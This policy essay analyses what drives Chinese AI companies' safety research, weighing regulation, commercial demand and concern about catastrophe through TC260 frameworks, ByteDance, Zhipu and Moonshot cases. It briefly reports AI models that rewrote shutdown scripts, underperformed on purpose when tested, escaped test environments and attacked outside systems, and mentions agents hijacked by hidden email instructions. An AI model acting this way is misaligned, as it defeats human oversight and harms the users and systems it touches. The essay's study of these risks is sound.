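ChinaTalk reports that a registration review usually takes two to five months, but that a rejected company may wait a year in total before it can launch. Passing can also bring in money, because many cities offer computing vouchers, research subsidies or cash rewards only to companies with a registered model. Some schemes advertise payments of more than a million yuan, though registration doesn't guarantee one.

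In 2026 the government turned its attention to agents. TC260 drafted a guide to using OpenClaw safely, from installation to removal, and in April it named agent safety and guardrails among its six priorities for new standards, according to AI Safety in China. In May the CAC and other agencies issued a policy document on agents. According to the summary in 郑嘉意's *字节Seed单设安全部门* (2026), users must keep the final say over an agent's decisions, and agents must not exceed the authority users give them. The document also calls for attack detection, permission controls and third-party testing.

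TC260's Framework 3.0 followed on 14 September. It describes models that rewrote shutdown scripts, deliberately performed badly when they recognised a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. It divides the risks of agents into those involving identity and permissions, planning, tools, and memory, and an appendix sets out how to manage them. Companies have the main responsibility, and their own assessments are to be combined with outside checks and spot checks by regulators, according to China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, said that China still lacked regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of guardrails. A company that expects rules on these subjects has a reason to study them now.

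Framework 3.0 isn't binding. But regulators may use it as a benchmark, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said in the China Daily interview *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Since issuing its generative AI rules, the CAC has relied largely on these annual frameworks rather than many new laws, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Parliament added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, but it created no new binding duties for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

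Voluntary guidance can become compulsory quickly in China. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) notes that TC260 drafted a plan for detailed standards only four months after its first framework. Standards for labelling AI-generated content were in force within another nine months.

The best evidence that companies mainly respond to rules comes from Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society, who talked to people at the 2026 conference. He concluded that China's leading laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance duty and not as a research priority of their own. Developers told him they already found the existing rules burdensome. If he is right, they will do only enough safety work to comply. ChinaTalk found that regulators had reacted little when leading Chinese models did poorly on tests of weapons misuse or misalignment, so compliance alone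 gives companies little reason to improve those results.

### Commerce

ByteDance's Seed laboratory gave a business reason for its new safety department. Its October 2026 recruitment post described safety and alignment as core capabilities that determine whether a company can deploy its models at scale, according to AsiaOne. Seed was trying to attract safety researchers, so it had a reason to stress the importance of their work. But the argument makes sense for agents, because an agent can delete a customer's files by mistake, which is worse than a chatbot giving a bad answer.

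ByteDance has a lot to lose from such mistakes. Its Seed2.1 model, released in June 2026, can use tools and carry out tasks in several steps, and its Doubao app had 382 million active users that month, according to 郑嘉意. A failure affecting one user in 100,000 would reach almost 4,000 people. Business customers also want clear limits on what an agent may do, records of what it did, and a way to deal with errors. Without these, they may let an agent write text without giving it access to their internal systems.

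Graylin found that text chatbots and general assistants earn little in China and that a growing share of Chinese laboratories' revenue comes from abroad. A bank in Brazil does not need a filter that enforces Chinese political rules, but it will care whether a hidden instruction in an email can take over its AI agent. Sales abroad should therefore encourage research on privacy, hijacking and reliability in many languages.

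Some companies also sell safety services. China's registration system creates compulsory demand for them, whereas Western firms that test models depend mostly on voluntary customers. BotSmart, for example, sells tests of a model's "ideological alignment" along with help with registration. Nick Corvino, who wrote ChinaTalk's study, expects the CAC to make companies liable for what their agents do and leave them to solve the technical problem. Companies would then need tests that find real failures, because good paperwork would no longer protect them.

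### What the share prospectuses tell investors

Zhipu and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong on consecutive days in January 2026. Each first had to publish a prospectus telling investors about its business and risks. Zhipu warned that complying with six Chinese AI regulations would be a burden, according to The Biggish's *Zhipu AI IPO prospectus flags compliance burden from six Chinese AI regulations*. The warnings covered content censorship, data security and restrictions on military use. In this account, safety appears mainly as a legal burden, which fits what developers told Graylin.

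Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* welcomed both companies' disclosures as a new way to see how major developers talk about safety internally. A company that misleads investors can face legal action, so its claims in a prospectus deserve more trust than those in a launch post. The risk warnings in a prospectus are weaker evidence of the company's priorities, because lawyers tend to list everything that could go wrong. A separate figure for safety research would be much more useful, but neither of these accounts includes one.

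The Zhipu and MiniMax listings probably strengthened the commercial motive for safety research. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* explains that most Chinese AI companies are much shorter of cash than their American rivals. Shareholders may ask why a loss-making company is paying for research that no customer or regulator wants. DeepSeek faces less of this pressure. Graylin describes it as partly state-owned, with no conventional business model, and valued largely as a national champion. The need to win sales therefore explains less of DeepSeek's safety work than of Zhipu's.

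### Concern about severe risk

Some of the people who run these companies worried about severe risks before any rule required them to address those risks. In March 2024, Chinese and foreign scientists met in Beijing and agreed on a statement of "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks and deceiving its makers. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the statement. ByteDance's head of research, Li Hang, also signed, but only in a personal capacity.

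Such fears became much less hypothetical in 2026. By May, the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos had helped put AI safety back on the agenda for talks between China and the United States, according to ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*. That summer, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Chinese models were also getting better at hacking, so their developers had to consider what people might do with them.

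Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference as Graylin, saw a major change in Chinese thinking. He writes that a year earlier foreign observers were asking where China's AI safety institute was, but by July 2026 the question was how China's many safety institutions should divide the work. He also thought the official meaning of *anquan* was beginning to cover loss of control and dangerous misuse. President Xi Jinping discussed AI safety in his opening speech, and a leading safety researcher joked to Triolo that the remarks "could have been written by me".

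Triolo's and Graylin's accounts, published side by side, conflict less than they first appear to because they draw on different groups. Triolo's main examples are Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua University and the institute of the Beijing scientist Zeng Yi, while Graylin reported what developers and people close to the regulators had told him. Views at research institutes can change well before company budgets do. Both men also depended on whom they happened to meet, and speakers at a government-backed conference have reason to repeat the president's themes.

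The institutes don't all agree with one another, either. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged in a report on AI safety that highly advanced AI might escape human control, but ranked this a medium-to-low priority for governance because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. A company that followed this think tank's priorities would not hurry to study loss of control.

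### Testing the explanations against events

Each motive, taken alone, would produce a different pattern of research.

| | Regulation | Commerce | Concern about severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | Banned content, training data, guardrails and, since 2026, agents | Privacy, reliability, hijacked agents, needless refusals | Weapons, cyberattacks, deception, loss of control |
| Timing | Before registration or a new standard | Around product launches and large contracts | When models approach dangerous abilities, whatever the rules |
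| Spending | Enough to pass | As much as extra sales will repay | Some work that brings neither approval nor sales |

Regulation is a good explanation for most of the content safety work. Baidu's article on red-teaming, which emphasizes Chinese rules, appeared two months after TC260's guidance. Huawei's retrained version of R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard came out in September 2025, weeks before the national standard took effect, and both cover political content. But Qwen3Guard also works in 119 languages, far more than Alibaba needs to satisfy the CAC. Foreign customers and developers are a better explanation for the number of languages.

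Regulation does not explain every project. Tencent's researchers misled a Tesla with stickers in 2019, four years before the generative AI rules. ByteDance's work on unlearning appeared after those rules, but the team was in California and tested foreign models on questions in English. The work looks more like ordinary research at a technology company than preparation for a Chinese inspection.

Regulators and customers both want a chatbot that answers ordinary questions, so regulation and commerce explain research on needless refusals equally well. Alibaba served both groups when it trained a small model to refuse less often while staying safe.

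The most interesting decisions, from the second half of 2026, are also the hardest to explain because so much happened at once.

| 2026 | Event | Motive it would strengthen |
|---|---|---|
| May | Government policy on agents | Regulation |
| June | ByteDance releases Seed2.1 | Commerce |
| July | Press reports of possible limits on foreign access to top Chinese models | Regulation |
| Summer | OpenAI's model attacks Hugging Face | Concern, commerce |
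| 14 August | **Zhipu launches GLM-5.3 and delays its weights** | |
| 14 September | TC260 publishes Framework 3.0 | Regulation |
| 13 October | **News of ByteDance's safety department** | |
| 24 October | **Moonshot AI limits Kimi's hacking ability** | |

A month before Framework 3.0 appeared, Zhipu delayed releasing the GLM-5.3 weights, though no published rule required it to. The model's hacking scores had risen sharply, so concern is a reasonable explanation. But Reuters and the *Financial Times* had reported in July that the authorities might restrict foreign access to the most capable Chinese models, and Zhipu may have wanted to avert a ban by showing that companies could release such models responsibly. It was also offering the model to security companies, and a careful launch would reassure them. Laboratory leaders told Graylin that the government was not pressing them to close their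 models, which is slight evidence against fear of a ban as a motive.

Concern about safety explains Moonshot's decision better than commercial motives do, because security companies pay for the hacking ability that Moonshot removed. But China had proposed export controls on AI with hacking abilities around the time that Zhipu released its weights, and Concordia AI covered new export controls in the same October newsletter as the Kimi limits. A company with customers abroad might well give up some hacking ability to protect its right to export. The case for concern would be stronger if Moonshot had limited an ability that no regulator had mentioned.

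All three motives would have given ByteDance a reason to create its new department. The department came five months after the policy on agents, four months after Seed2.1 and one month after Framework 3.0, and the news report that announced it mentioned cyberattacks by escaped agents. 郑嘉意 sees a clear overlap between the department's duties and the government's demands but doubts that regulation alone explains the reorganisation. That doubt seems right, though we can't tell from the dates how much each motive contributed.

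The strongest evidence that companies worry about catastrophe is research that no regulator asked for and no customer would buy, such as Xiaohongshu's work on supervising superhuman AI and Alibaba's on debate between models. But such projects are cheap, and they may reflect individual scientists' interests rather than their employers' fears. Scientists also care about their reputations, a motive largely separate from pressure from the CAC, demand from customers or fear of catastrophe. DeepSeek, for example, added a safety evaluation to its R1 paper because *Nature*'s reviewers asked for more on safety.

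The signatures on the Beijing statement were a poor guide to what the companies did next. Zhipu made its first prominent release decision on safety grounds 29 months after the statement, and ByteDance announced its department after 31. The companies can fairly argue that the models of 2024 were too weak to need such measures, but concern still led to visible spending only once new rules, new products and real incidents also gave them reasons to spend.

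### Does a shortage of computing power crowd out safety tests?

Several people at the conference told Graylin that American limits on chip exports make Chinese AI less safe. They argued that a laboratory with too few chips has less computing power to spare for testing and is more likely to cut corners. They said that if the United States really cared about safety, it would let Chinese companies have more computing power.

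Chinese companies are short of advanced AI chips. Chinese engineers described Huawei's as about two generations behind the best foreign ones, and most of the leading laboratories still train their largest models on Nvidia hardware that they access through partners abroad. Adapting a model to Chinese chips also takes up engineers' time. Some safety tests need a lot of computing time. ExploitGym has 869 tasks, and at six hours each, one full run could take more than 5,000 hours of agent time. To measure the effect of the limits it placed on Kimi, Moonshot needed a second version of the model trained without them.

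However, managers still decide what share of a company's chips goes to safety research, even though export controls affect the total. If a company has 10,000 chips and gives 1% of them to safety, raising the share to 2% would give its safety team 200 chips instead of 100, the same gain as doubling the company's supply. ByteDance, for example, promised its safety researchers resources comparable to those of its frontier model teams.

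Much safety work also needs few chips. ByteDance's unlearning method, for example, took a small fraction of the computing time of RLHF. Publishing the results of completed tests takes almost no extra resources, yet leading developers published safety results for very few of their models. Any developers that hadn't run such tests still had enough computing power to keep releasing new versions.

Competition limits companies' freedom to move chips from training to safety testing. A start-up that does so may fall behind its rivals, and Chinese laboratories have fewer chips to move than American ones. But the same pressure would apply if they had more, and they might use every extra chip to train a stronger model, which would then need more testing.

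The people who make this argument also want the controls lifted. The request Graylin heard most often was for removal from American sanctions and export-control lists. They could still be right, and a larger chip supply may soon test their claim. Triolo expects Chinese developers to get more domestic chips and more access to Nvidia hardware abroad. If they don't test more as their supply grows, the main obstacle was probably that testing wasn't a priority, rather than a lack of chips.

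### Are Chinese and Western ideas of safety converging?

The benefits of regulation depend on what Chinese officials mean by safety. Companies' compliance spending will fund research into severe risks if officials expand their idea of safety to include them, but it will mainly produce better censorship if that idea remains mostly political.

Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment think the official view of AI risks is widening. They studied Framework 2.0, which TC260 published in September 2025. It warned that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and advised developers to keep sensitive material on these weapons out of their training data. It also covered loss of human control and suggested emergency shutdown mechanisms. Sheehan and Singer concluded that the framework probably wasn't meant mainly for foreigners, because TC260 released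 it at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations meetings a week later, and the first version had already led to Chinese standards.

Alex Colville of the China Media Project thinks that people who talk of convergence overlook what companies have to do. He says Sheehan, Singer and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, are among those who overstate it. Chinese and Western companies may both promise "red-teaming", but the Chinese standard puts violations of "core socialist values" at the top of its list of risks. A set of sample questions, partly written by one of the bodies behind the standard, treats advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible forms of terrorism or extremism. Colville adds that one of the catastrophic risks Western researchers warn about is AI that helps a government control information.

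The two sides agree on more than their argument suggests. Sheehan and Singer acknowledge that control of political content has driven China's binding AI rules and will probably remain the top priority. They also think the government gives more weight to developing AI than to its risks. Colville accepts that some of the standard's 31 risks match international ones and that scientists are right to discuss catastrophic risks with China. Sheehan and Singer focus mainly on the concerns officials have added, and officials can add one, such as biological weapons, without dropping others. Colville focuses mainly on what a company must do before launching a product.

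Later events support Carnegie's position on which risks cause concern. Framework 3.0 covers models that deceive their testers or resist shutdown, and preventing loss of control is one of its five principles. By September 2026 the regulator was also highlighting loss of control and the combination of AI and biology, according to the headline of a Concordia AI newsletter. Colville's point about compulsory rules still stands, because Framework 3.0 is voluntary while the content standard is compulsory.

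Graylin thinks joint work on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons has a better chance with Chinese officials than proposals about loss of control. That would be a partial convergence, limited to dangers from criminals and terrorists rather than from the models themselves. TC260's coming standards on agents could show whether the convergence goes further. If they set a compulsory limit on how often an agent may exceed its authority, as exact as the 96% figure for training data, companies would have the same reason to study loss of control that they already have for studying banned content.
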